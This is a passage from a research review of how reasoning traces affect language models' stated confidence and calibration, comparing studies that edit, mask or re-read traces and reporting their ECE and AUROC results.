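| Maths | Stated confidence, with reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Maths | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

With similar budgets, stated confidence came close to semantic entropy on factual questions. On maths it needed about 3,500 tokens to come close, though the answers given with it were right more than twice as often.

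Podolak and Verma base their trace-reading view partly on these results, but the results support a weaker claim. Disagreement among ten short answers, all given without reasoning, predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.88 over all the questions. So the spread of the model's answers already contained information about its errors before any deliberation, but the model failed to express that information in a single stated number. To do so, it may need to see the alternatives in writing, or it may only need the extra computation from writing more tokens.

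Yoon and colleagues found less benefit from budget forcing. They let reasoning models finish their traces, then appended "Wait" and had them continue, but calibration did not reliably improve. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from text the model would have written anyway. The Cleisthenes trace is about 300 words long, so on an easy factual question a budget of a few hundred tokens may do little more than restore the model's normal deliberation. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the quality of the thinking probably matters more than the quantity.

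### When more reasoning inflates confidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini between low, medium and high on five benchmarks. On average, calibration improved with more reasoning, although they summarize the result as growing overconfidence. The change in calibration depended on how accuracy changed. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points from low to high effort, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points. On StrategyQA, which was already fairly easy for the models, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

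A model's average confidence can rise while its ECE falls. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the models' average confidence on GPQA rose by about 5.3 points, which is the 10.8-point gain in accuracy minus the 5.5-point drop in ECE.

In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Mei and colleagues also looked only at questions that a model got wrong at all three levels of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. This is good evidence that reasoning can strengthen a mistaken belief, at least in o3-mini. But the selection excluded any question that the model got right after deeper reasoning, leaving those where its errors were most persistent.

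They also tested whether it helps to have a fresh instance of the model read the trace and state its confidence in the original answer, without giving a new one. In their example, a model gives 1961 instead of 1969 as the year Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra, and states 75% confidence. The fresh instance finds that the trace relies on rough biographical guesses and lowers the confidence to 20%.

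Asking the models to look for flaws in their reasoning improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, most clearly on SimpleQA. But Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. A more neutral prompt slightly worsened average ECE across the models. Asking for flaws may lower a model's confidence whether or not its reasoning is flawed, which would improve ECE if the model was overconfident. Mei and colleagues measured the effect with ECE and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, so their scores don't show whether the models lowered their confidence on right answers or wrong ones.

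*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models at three successive stages of training: ordinary chat models, models trained to imitate long reasoning traces, and models that had also had reinforcement learning on maths or coding problems. On reasoning tasks, calibration improved at each stage. On AIME, a maths competition, ECE fell from 0.752 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.240 for R1-Distill and 0.183 for Skywork-32B, which also had reinforcement learning. AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813 and then 0.928 across the same models.

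On SimpleQA, R1-Distill was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5 (ECE of 0.702 against 0.623), and AUROC was about the same for all three models. The reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, both sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unattempted, compared with 76 for R1-Distill and 63 for Skywork. Deliberation did not give these models the facts they lacked, and it seems to have made them more willing to guess.

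Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report the most negative result, but they did not measure the model's confidence in its own answers. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess the missing label. "Overconfident" here means that the model's labels were higher than the experts' on average. Such a model overrates the evidence for claims about the climate, but this doesn't show whether it overrates its own chance of guessing the label correctly.

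As the thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, this bias rose from 6% to 21.3%. In a similar test on classifications of cancer risks, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate labels rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, a gain of ten statements out of 300. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. Letting the model search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%, a much larger gain than extra thinking produced.

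*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible mechanism for growing overconfidence. In its model, the first step of a trace picks a hypothesis, and all later steps depend on it. Stated confidence increases with the trace's internal consistency, measured, for example, by the share of tokens that support the hypothesis. If later text is at least as likely as earlier text to support the hypothesis, expected confidence never falls as the trace grows. Accuracy doesn't change, because the answer is right only if the original hypothesis was.

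This is a mathematical trace-reading account. It fits the questions that o3-mini always got wrong, but not a model that reconsiders, as R1-Distill did in the Cleisthenes trace. The proof assumes that the model does not reconsider, although Yoon and colleagues credit reconsidering for good calibration.

### Token probabilities in vision-language models

When models answer questions about images, reasoning affects some measures of confidence differently from others. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, scored how well each measure ranked correct answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, the probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.432 when Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, 0.219 when it reasoned first, and 0.011 in the version trained to reason. Accuracy rose across the same three conditions,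 from 63.6% to 70.4% to 80.3%.

Welch and colleagues argue that this happens because the trace has usually settled on an answer, right or wrong, before the model formally gives it. To test this, they masked every mention of the final answer in the traces for 3,900 answers to questions about photographs. The ranking score of the token probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

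Self-reported confidence was the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct. It showed no systematic inflation. Prompting the model to reason raised its ranking score from 0.473 to 0.557 on MathVista and also improved it on another set of difficult problems, but lowered it from 0.709 to 0.314 on pictures of pets, where reasoning adds little. In the version trained to reason, the score was lower on all four datasets.

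These results provide little evidence about how a model uses its own trace, because Welch and colleagues define the context of the yes-or-no question as the original question, the image and the answer, without the trace. A self-report made without the trace may differ from one made at the end of it, even for the same answer.

### Why the results conflict

Three of these papers tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which makes them easier to compare. In each row of the table, the arrow points from the value with less deliberation to the value with more.

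| Comparison | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, no trace → full trace (Yoon and colleagues) | TriviaQA | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.15 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.78 |
| R1-Distill, 16 → 223 tokens (Podolak and Verma) | Factual | 0.51 → 0.53 | – | 0.66 → 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill (Yoon and colleagues) | TriviaQA | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill (Zeng and colleagues) | SimpleQA | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
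| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill (Zeng and colleagues) | AIME | 0.10 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.24 | 0.70 → 0.81 |

The last three rows compare the same two models. The reasoning model has better ECE on TriviaQA but worse ECE on SimpleQA, although both datasets test recall. AUROC hardly differs between the models on either dataset, so for this pair, the dispute about whether reasoning helps on factual questions is almost entirely about the level of confidence. The SimpleQA scores leave out unattempted questions, so the two models' scores there cover different sets of questions.

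The large improvement on AIME comes partly from higher accuracy. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 0.85 for Qwen2.5 (0.10 + 0.75) and 0.90 for R1-Distill (0.66 + 0.24). Accuracy rose by 56 points and confidence by about 5, so ECE fell mainly because the answers got better. On TriviaQA, where accuracy barely differed, the same sum gives about 0.85 for Qwen2.5 and at most 0.77 for R1-Distill, so the reasoning model's average confidence was lower there.

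The effect of more reasoning on confidence also depends on how much the model was already doing. When Podolak and Verma increased reasoning from none to a few hundred tokens, confidence in wrong answers fell. Mei and colleagues studied models that were already reasoning, and found that confidence in persistent errors rose when they raised effort from low to high. Early deliberation probably brings up alternatives that the model had not considered. On a question it always gets wrong, the model may find only more reasons for the same answer as it deliberates further.

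Zeng and colleagues found that models left to set their own reasoning length state higher confidence when the reasoning is shorter or less elaborate. Welch and colleagues found the same in vision-language models after controlling for whether the answer was correct. This is consistent with the studies in which longer reasoning raised confidence, because models that set their own length write more on questions they have trouble with, whereas a budget set by a researcher can produce a long trace on an easy question too.

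This pattern fits the mediated account, but it also fits the question-only account, because a question that looks hard could independently cause both a long trace and low stated confidence. Comparing several traces for the same question would help to distinguish the two accounts.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

With q for the question, r for the trace and a for the answer, the two kinds of confidence that *CALIBER* separates have different targets:

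before: P(correct | q)  after: P(correct | q, r, a).

Stated confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones better after reasoning than before it, and this improvement needn't mean that the model has got better at judging itself. Suppose a model solves a certain puzzle in six attempts out of ten. Before each attempt, the best estimate of its chance of success is 0.6. Because that estimate is the same for every attempt, it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. After an attempt, the best estimate could be close to 1 if the solution checks out and close to 0 if it contains a contradiction.

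Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, who developed CALIBER, trained two models to state both numbers in one response. The training rewarded the first number for matching the share of correct answers over many attempts at the question, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was right. The average confidence of the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, was as follows:

| Dataset | Before, correct | Before, wrong | After, correct | After, wrong |
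|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.868 | 0.646 |
| TriviaQA | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.797 | 0.525 |
| GPQA | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.648 | 0.504 |
| SimpleQA | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.534 | 0.443 |

Before reasoning, this model was about 90% confident on every dataset, although its accuracy ranged from 82% on the maths problems to 5% on SimpleQA. Its confidence at that stage was a very poor guide to which questions it could solve. After reasoning, its confidence was clearly lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model's confidence before reasoning was a better guide. On the maths problems, it averaged 78.5% when the model went on to answer correctly and 62.6% when it did not.

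One of the smaller model's errors shows how a reasoning trace can contain evidence that the answer is wrong. The problem says that one person has flu and that 196 people have it after two rounds of infection, and asks how many people each person infects per round. The model wrote 1 + x + x² = 196, found no whole-number solution, and guessed 14. Its confidence fell from 0.80 before reasoning to 0.30 afterwards. The right equation is (1 + x)² = 196, which gives 13. Even without knowing this, a reader could see from the trace that 14 doesn't satisfy the equation the model wrote.

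These models were trained in confidence, so they show what a model can learn to do with its reasoning. Ordinary reasoning models may do less. In the same study, rewarding the smaller model only for correct answers raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.9%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502, which made that confidence useless for spotting errors. Zeng and colleagues found higher AUROC on reasoning tasks after reinforcement learning, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the training.

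*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence before and after solving in two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Confidence was often better after solving, but Claude's got worse on logic problems, where its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The fall in AUROC means that Claude's confidence became worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. Confidence shifted less on TriviaQA, where questions require less reasoning.

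### Text and hidden states change together

In the cut-point experiment, confidence changed along the trace while the question stayed the same, which is evidence against the strict question-only account. A weaker version could still be true, in which deliberation mainly improves the model's estimate of how hard the question is. That alone would raise an AUROC computed over many questions.

The experiment is much less useful for distinguishing trace-reading from direct access because the text and the hidden states change together, as in the Cleisthenes example. New sentences give a trace-reading model more evidence, but an internal signal may also become more accurate as the model recalls and checks facts. Both accounts therefore predict better calibration by the end of deliberation.

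Better calibration after deliberation does not, on its own, support one account over the other, and both can also explain the failures. When a model keeps defending a wrong answer in its trace, the trace looks convincing to a reader, and writing it may strengthen the model's internal commitment to that answer. Budget forcing does not separate the two accounts, because adding "Wait" prompts the model to write new arguments as well as to compute for longer. Yoon and colleagues went further by removing particular kinds of text from finished traces, and Podolak and Verma gave the traces to a different model.

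## What happens to confidence when the reasoning trace is edited or hidden

If a model infers its confidence from its reasoning trace, removing a doubt from the trace while keeping the question the same should raise its confidence, and removing a successful check should lower it. Removing the whole trace should make its confidence less predictive of which answers are right. Experiments like these have given conflicting results. One large reasoning model's confidence depended heavily on what its trace contained, while smaller models often stated nearly the same confidence whatever text researchers gave them.

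### Removing hedges and rejected alternatives

Yoon and colleagues removed parts of the traces that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written for TriviaQA and NonambigQA questions, then had the model give its answer and confidence again from what was left. They first cut the explicit confidence reasoning, a closing passage in which the model assesses its own thinking. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the remaining text in two ways. In one version, it removed or neutralized hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In the other, it also cut alternatives and backtracking, keeping only what directly supported the final answer. Each row of the table therefore reflects more removal than the one above it.

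| What the model was given | TriviaQA ECE | Brier | AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| No confidence reasoning | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.247 | 0.718 |
| Also no hedges | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.784 |
| Also no alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.320 | 0.728 |
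| No trace | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.618 |

Accuracy stayed at 72–73% on TriviaQA and 49–50% on NonambigQA with every version of the trace, and was about 3 points lower without one.

Removing the confidence reasoning made little difference. Yoon and colleagues conclude that good calibration comes mainly from thinking about the question rather than about confidence. However, the text before the cut could still contain self-assessment. In one trace they print, about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, that text already includes "fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure", so the cut removed only the second of two assessments.

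Removing hedges made the model overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it stated almost only 95% or 65% confidence, and its answers were generally right at 95% but not at 65%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model using just two values, but merging confidence levels turns ordered pairs into ties, which count half. This raises AUROC only if the finer levels had ranked answers worse than chance, so the model must also have become better at sorting its answers into the two groups. Many of the original hedges may have been a stylistic habit that appeared with right and wrong answers alike.

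The linear version raised ECE the most. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on NonambigQA (accuracy plus ECE) was about 0.68 with the confidence reasoning removed, 0.76 with the hedges removed and 0.84 with the linear trace. This is the direction we would expect if the model infers its confidence from the trace, since a trace that expresses no doubt and considers no alternative answers makes a stronger case for its answer. On TriviaQA, ECE was slightly higher with the linear trace than with no trace.

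The linear rewrite's effect on discrimination depends on the baseline. Compared with the trace without confidence reasoning, the starting point for both rewrites, it lowered AUROC on TriviaQA (0.763 to 0.734) but slightly raised it on NonambigQA (0.718 to 0.728). Compared with the hedge-free rewrite, it lowered AUROC by 0.103 on TriviaQA and 0.056 on NonambigQA. The second comparison better isolates the alternatives and backtracking, so the alternatives seem to help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, although the linear trace is also much shorter.

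### What else GPT-4.1 may have changed

The Order of the Elephant trace shows how hard it is to remove hedges without changing the evidence. The model had considered Sweden and Norway and written "I don't recall any orders named Elephant from those countries". Removing the hedges changed this to "there are no orders named Elephant from those countries". The edit turns a gap in the model's memory into a claim that rules out both countries, which makes Denmark more likely. A rise in confidence could therefore come from the stronger evidence rather than the missing hedges.

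GPT-4.1 also probably knows the answers to many of the trivia questions. If it wrote true claims a little more firmly than false ones, the rewritten traces would carry its judgement of the answers, and the other model's AUROC would rise. Yoon and colleagues told it not to fix factual errors. They also inspected 100 hedge-free traces and judged 91 of them both free of hedges and faithful to the original, but checking traces one at a time would not reveal a slight average difference in firmness. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would explain the puzzling improvement in AUROC.

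In the linear version, the same trace shrank from about 250 words to 60. This removes computation as well as evidence, and the remaining text supports only one answer. Welch and colleagues found a related effect in vision-language models, which tended to assign the predicted answer a higher token probability when the trace mentioned it more often, even when it was wrong. Yoon and colleagues' comparison also lacks a control in which GPT-4.1 paraphrases the trace but keeps its hedges and alternatives, so some of the change may come from reading another model's prose.

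### Replacing parts of the trace in small vision-language models

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied models that answer questions about images, mainly Qwen3-VL with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested VL-Calibration, a version that other researchers had trained to state separate confidence scores for its perception of the image and its reasoning. They divided each response into a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer, replaced one part, and compared the model's probabilities for each confidence score from 0 to 10.

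Their measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the two distributions over scores and M is their average,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over the scores. With logarithms to base 2, JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Yang and colleagues treat values up to 0.1 as almost no change. The table gives the share of comparisons below that threshold on four sets of visual maths problems.

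| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Reasoning was the most influential part in both models. In Qwen3-VL-4B, replacing it changed the distribution by more than the threshold in about four out of five comparisons. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that confidence is largely independent of the trace.

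The threshold is also loose. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of stating 9 and a 10% chance of stating 5, and a new trace changes these to 60% and 40%. Expected confidence falls from 0.86 to 0.74, but JSD is only about 0.09. Yet JSD reaches its maximum if a model switches from always stating 8 to always stating 9, because the measure ignores how far apart the scores are.

A bigger problem is that confidence often had no good reason to change. A different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote the replacement descriptions and reasoning. It was told to describe the image differently but accurately, or to solve the problem another way, and to keep the same final answer in both cases. A careful reader should be about equally confident in an answer after reading either of two sound arguments for it. Replacing the answer is a better test, because the model then has to rate one answer while the trace supports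 another. Even so, the confidence distribution barely changed in well over half of the comparisons.

The figures for VL-Calibration are higher partly because it produces two scores, and Yang and colleagues averaged the JSD of each. If a new image description moves the visual score by 0.18 and correctly leaves the reasoning score alone, the average is 0.09 and the case counts as unchanged. For the other methods they tested, Yang and colleagues report that calibration training reduced this independence without eliminating it. So the finding that training makes confidence less responsive applies to VL-Calibration, not to calibration training in general.

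### Masking the trace

Yang and colleagues also hid the trace by masking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. The trace stayed in place, but nothing after it could use the masked tokens. The answer remained visible. Confidence fell modestly as they masked 25%, 50% and then 75% of the trace's tokens at random, but rose again when they masked all of them.

Although confidence rose between partial and full masking, Qwen3-VL's average confidence was still lower with the trace fully masked than with it intact, by 0.043 at 4 billion parameters and 0.079 at 8 billion. Confidence may dip under partial masking because random gaps leave garbled text, whereas full masking leaves an image, a question and an answer, which is a familiar input.

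The two figures are values of the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), which Yang and colleagues propose as an addition to ECE and AUROC. The first form, TGS-self, is average confidence with the model's own trace minus average confidence with the trace masked. For VL-Calibration, it was −0.012 at 4 billion parameters (indistinguishable from zero) and −0.018 at 8 billion. Yang and colleagues interpret values near zero as a sign that confidence does not depend on the trace.

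That interpretation is unsafe because a good judge should lower its confidence after reading a bad trace. Suppose a model gets 40% of answers right and states a confidence of 0.5 for every answer when it can't see the trace. With the trace, it states 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. Average confidence is still 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, so TGS-self is exactly zero, even though the trace raises AUROC from 0.5 to 1. VL-Calibration's results somewhat resemble this example. At 4 billion parameters, its two most negative scores were on MathVision and Geo3K, where the base model had been most overconfident, and its highest was on A-OKVQA, where the base model was almost perfectly calibrated. Calculating TGS-self separately for right and wrong answers would settle the question.

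The second form, TGS-pair, avoids this problem by comparing confidence after a good trace with confidence after the same trace containing one error. A 72-billion-parameter model, given the correct answer, wrote the good traces. A smaller model then created observation errors by changing one observation, and reasoning errors by inserting one arithmetic or logical mistake. A simple rule created answer errors by changing the final answer. Traces with reasoning errors kept the correct final answer, so a model that checks only the answer would treat them the same as the good traces. The benchmark has about 18,300 pairs for each kind of error.

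| Model | AUROC | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.537 | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.764 | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.561 | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.768 | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

These averages over ten benchmarks are the strongest evidence in the paper. Calibration training greatly improved AUROC and ECE but did not make confidence respond more to errors in the trace, so VL-Calibration did not learn to find such errors.

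Still, every model had a positive average TGS-pair, so the errors did lower confidence slightly. The errors were also hard to spot, changing a median of 1.6% of the words in image descriptions and 1.3% in reasoning. When Yang and colleagues showed both versions to another vision-language model, it identified the faulty one in only 72–76% of pairs. Small models may fail to lower their confidence because they don't detect the error, rather than because they don't use the trace.

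### Confidence after "wait"

Yang and colleagues' last test used doubts that the models had written themselves. They searched traces for expressions such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake", which appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL's traces and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. They cut the trace just before each expression and again at the end of the sentence containing it, kept the original final answer, and elicited confidence at both points. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for VL-Calibration, and it did not drop systematically in either model. In one example, Qwen3-VL expressed doubt six times and then reported a confidence of 9 out of 10 in a wrong answer.

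This result is evidence against a crude form of trace-reading in which doubtful words automatically lower confidence. But "wait" only introduces a check, and the second cut often comes before the check's result. In the Cleisthenes trace, "But wait" introduces the observation that Solon's council had the wrong number of members, which brings the model closer to the right answer. Yoon and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to keep "Wait" when it removed hedges, reasoning that the word signals reevaluation rather than uncertainty. If they are right, confidence should rise after some of these sentences and fall after others, so we would expect no average drop. Confidence did change by more than 0.02 in half of VL-Calibration's cases.

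### Changing the answer but not the question

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) found in *ADVICE* that confidence can be insensitive even to the answer it is supposed to describe. They tested text-only models that answered without a reasoning trace. They gave Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B a question with each of up to 30 different answers that the model itself had generated, and compared the resulting confidence distributions in pairs. Most pairs had a Jensen-Shannon divergence close to zero, meaning the distributions were nearly identical. In a further test on Llama and a Mistral model, they replaced the answer with meaningless padding, and the models remained highly confident.

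Seo and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same TriviaQA question. The training pushed the two confidence distributions apart, required the right answer to get the higher confidence, and pulled the two values towards a sum of 1. About a thousand examples were enough for Gemma. Its AUROC rose from 0.527 to 0.774 on TriviaQA, with little change in accuracy, and from 0.501 to 0.659 on exam questions outside the training set. After training, confidence in the Llama and Mistral models dropped when the researchers hid the answer. The earlier insensitivity therefore reflected how the models produced confidence values by default, and did not show that they lacked usable information about their answers.

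Kim and Kang gave five small models answers and measured the models' confidence in them. An answer to an entirely different question received an average confidence of only 0.18, so the models could detect gross errors, but they were much worse at detecting plausible ones. The reference answer got less confidence than another model's wrong answer in 22% of pairs and the same confidence in 46%. Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. When TriviaQA accepted two spellings or names for one answer, the standard form got 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, about twice the 0.056 advantage of a right answer over a plausible wrong one.

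That preference for certain wordings has two possible explanations. The standard form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative, so the models may have responded to how readily they would have produced the words themselves. An outside reader could not tell this from the text. But standard names are also more familiar to everyone, so an outside reader might have the same preference.

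A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answer either as the model's own response or as part of the user's message. Kim and Kang report that it found chat models to be more confident when the answer appeared as their own. Because the answer is the same in both cases, the difference reflects neither better evidence nor greater difficulty.

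### One trace in several contexts

Another way to test the role of the trace is to keep it fixed and change the context around it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) had Qwen3-32B solve 500 maths problems, presented alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or after an unrelated exchange in the same conversation. They cut the last 64 tokens from each trace, placed it in each of several contexts, and asked for a confidence rating from ten named classes. The table gives the share of traces that received the highest rating, "Almost certain".

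| Where the model wrote the trace | Rated with problem alone | Rated after 128 tokens of Shakespeare | Rated after 16,000 tokens | Rated after another exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After another exchange | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

The traces in each row are identical, but irrelevant text made the model more confident in them. None of the four accounts predicts this, because Shakespeare adds no evidence about a maths problem and does not make it look easier. The model nearly always chose between the top two confidence classes, which are ten points apart, so the increase in the top class's share from 62.0% to 90.4% raises average confidence by only about 3 points.

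The columns show that the trace also mattered. With only the problem in context, traces written in that setting got the top confidence class in 62.0% of cases, compared with 41.2% for traces written after Shakespeare. The traces written after Shakespeare were about 30% shorter, mainly because the model did less checking after it first reached an answer. Less checking went with lower confidence, as trace-reading predicts, although the solutions may also have differed in other ways. When 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare preceded the problem, the gap shrank to 5 points.

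Rodionov and colleagues also had the model continue from the same nearly finished traces with and without 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added to the problem. With the added text, it wrote "wait" and "but" less often and ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases, compared with 21% without it. The extra context therefore raised confidence and suppressed checking separately, before any missing checks could affect the confidence. This fits the mediated account's claim that an internal state controls how much doubt a trace expresses, but it fits less well with the claim that the doubt must appear in the text before it can affect the reported confidence.

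### Insensitivity is not evidence of inner access

If confidence does not respond to changes in the trace, the model is probably not inferring it from the trace. Unchanged confidence is consistent with an internal signal, but also with the question-only account and with a fixed habit of stating high confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked simply for a percentage, reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. In a model like that, no edit can raise the stated confidence much, and a small loss of internal certainty might not lower it.

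Masking is also a problem for some versions of the direct-access account, because it blocks access to the hidden states at the masked positions as well as the words. In one reasoning model, Kumaran and colleagues found that information about the coming confidence builds up along the trace and peaks at its last token. If stated confidence depended on such a signal, masking should disturb it as much as it would if the model inferred its confidence from the text. Confidence that survives masking must come from the image, the question, the answer or the model's habitual level of confidence.

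If confidence came from an internal signal about a particular answer, it should also depend on which answer the model is rating. It hardly depended on the answer in the small models tested by Seo and colleagues and by Kim and Kang. The question-only account fits such models best, though not exactly. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar for calibrated models, which could achieve a low ECE by learning how often they are right at each level of difficulty.

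By contrast, Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill stated different confidence about the same questions when the text of its reasoning trace changed. The view that confidence depends only on the question cannot explain this. However, editing the text also changes the hidden states, so the result does not show whether the model infers its confidence from the trace or reads it directly from internal states.

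### Size, images and training

Confidence may be more sensitive to the reasoning trace in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. Yoon and colleagues' model had 32 billion parameters, while most of the insensitive models had fewer than 10 billion. Yoon and colleagues also found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models over ordinary ones grew with size. Within Qwen3-VL, both forms of TGS were higher at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion, but the share of image descriptions that could be replaced with almost no change in confidence also rose, from about 40% to 64–73%.

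Images can't be the main reason for this insensitivity, since Seo and colleagues found that text-only models were similarly insensitive to answers. But images may make it worse. The models in Yang and colleagues' study responded least to errors in the image description, perhaps because they could look at the image itself and needed the description less.

Training looks more important. Yang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-Instruct, a chat model, to think step by step, whereas R1-Distill learned in training to write long, self-correcting traces. In Yoon and colleagues' own data, the calibration of ordinary models did not improve steadily along the trace, so the two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to end each response with an audit of the reasoning and a confidence score,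 and rewarded scores that matched whether the answer was right. The resulting scores were more informative than those of matching models rewarded only for correct answers. Small models can learn to state useful confidence, but this comparison does not show that they base it on the trace.

VL-Calibration shows that confidence can be useful even when it depends little on the trace. The model also writes an analysis before its scores, and its training rewarded accurate confidence, but its scores responded only weakly to errors in the trace. Rewarding accurate confidence may not be enough to make scores depend on the trace if the difficulty of the question already predicts success well.

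The response format probably contributes as well. Yang and colleagues asked for digits, while Yoon and colleagues offered named classes with probability ranges. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and 80% when it gave a number. Asking for digits could therefore miss a sensitivity that would show up in words.

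### Are edited traces too unnatural?

An edited reasoning trace contains text that the model did not write and perhaps never would have. The model's confidence might fall because the text is strange, or stay the same because the model is less influenced by text that does not resemble its own reasoning. Researchers could mistake either reaction for evidence of how the model normally arrives at its confidence.

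The objection is strongest against random masking, which produces text that models don't encounter in ordinary use. It is weaker against Yang and colleagues' single-error edits, because another model judged 93.0% of the altered image descriptions and 91.8% of the altered reasoning passages natural. Even there, changes in confidence correlated weakly with the fluency of the edited reasoning (absolute correlations of 0.16 to 0.22), so style had some influence. A passage that looks natural to the judge can also be improbable for the model rating it.

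A subtler risk is that rewriting a whole trace may weaken the verbal links between its steps while keeping its claims. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) did this deliberately by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite each step separately. That study measured token probabilities, not stated confidence, but GPT-4.1 could have weakened the links in Yoon and colleagues' traces in a similar way. This might affect confidence, since Yang and colleagues found that substituting another model's different argument for the same answer usually changed Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence distribution.

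The unnaturalness of the edited traces probably doesn't explain the whole pattern in Yoon and colleagues' table. If strange text disrupted the model's confidence, removing hedges should have lowered AUROC, but AUROC improved. The largest rise in confidence also came with the linear trace, which is smooth and easy to read.

Researchers can avoid inserting text the model did not write by having it write several traces for the same question and comparing those that reach the same answer but express different amounts of doubt. Rodionov and colleagues made a similar comparison with their unedited traces but did not match the answers. However, researchers using this method do not control why the traces differ. A trace with more doubt may come from an attempt in which the model was already less certain, in which case the text and the internal signal would again both indicate lower confidence.

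## Whether an outside reader of the trace can recover the same confidence

Researchers can give an unedited trace to a different model and ask how confident the model that wrote it was. The second model should recover that confidence if the first inferred it from the trace, and do worse if the first read it from internal states.

### GPT-4o-mini reads DeepSeek's traces

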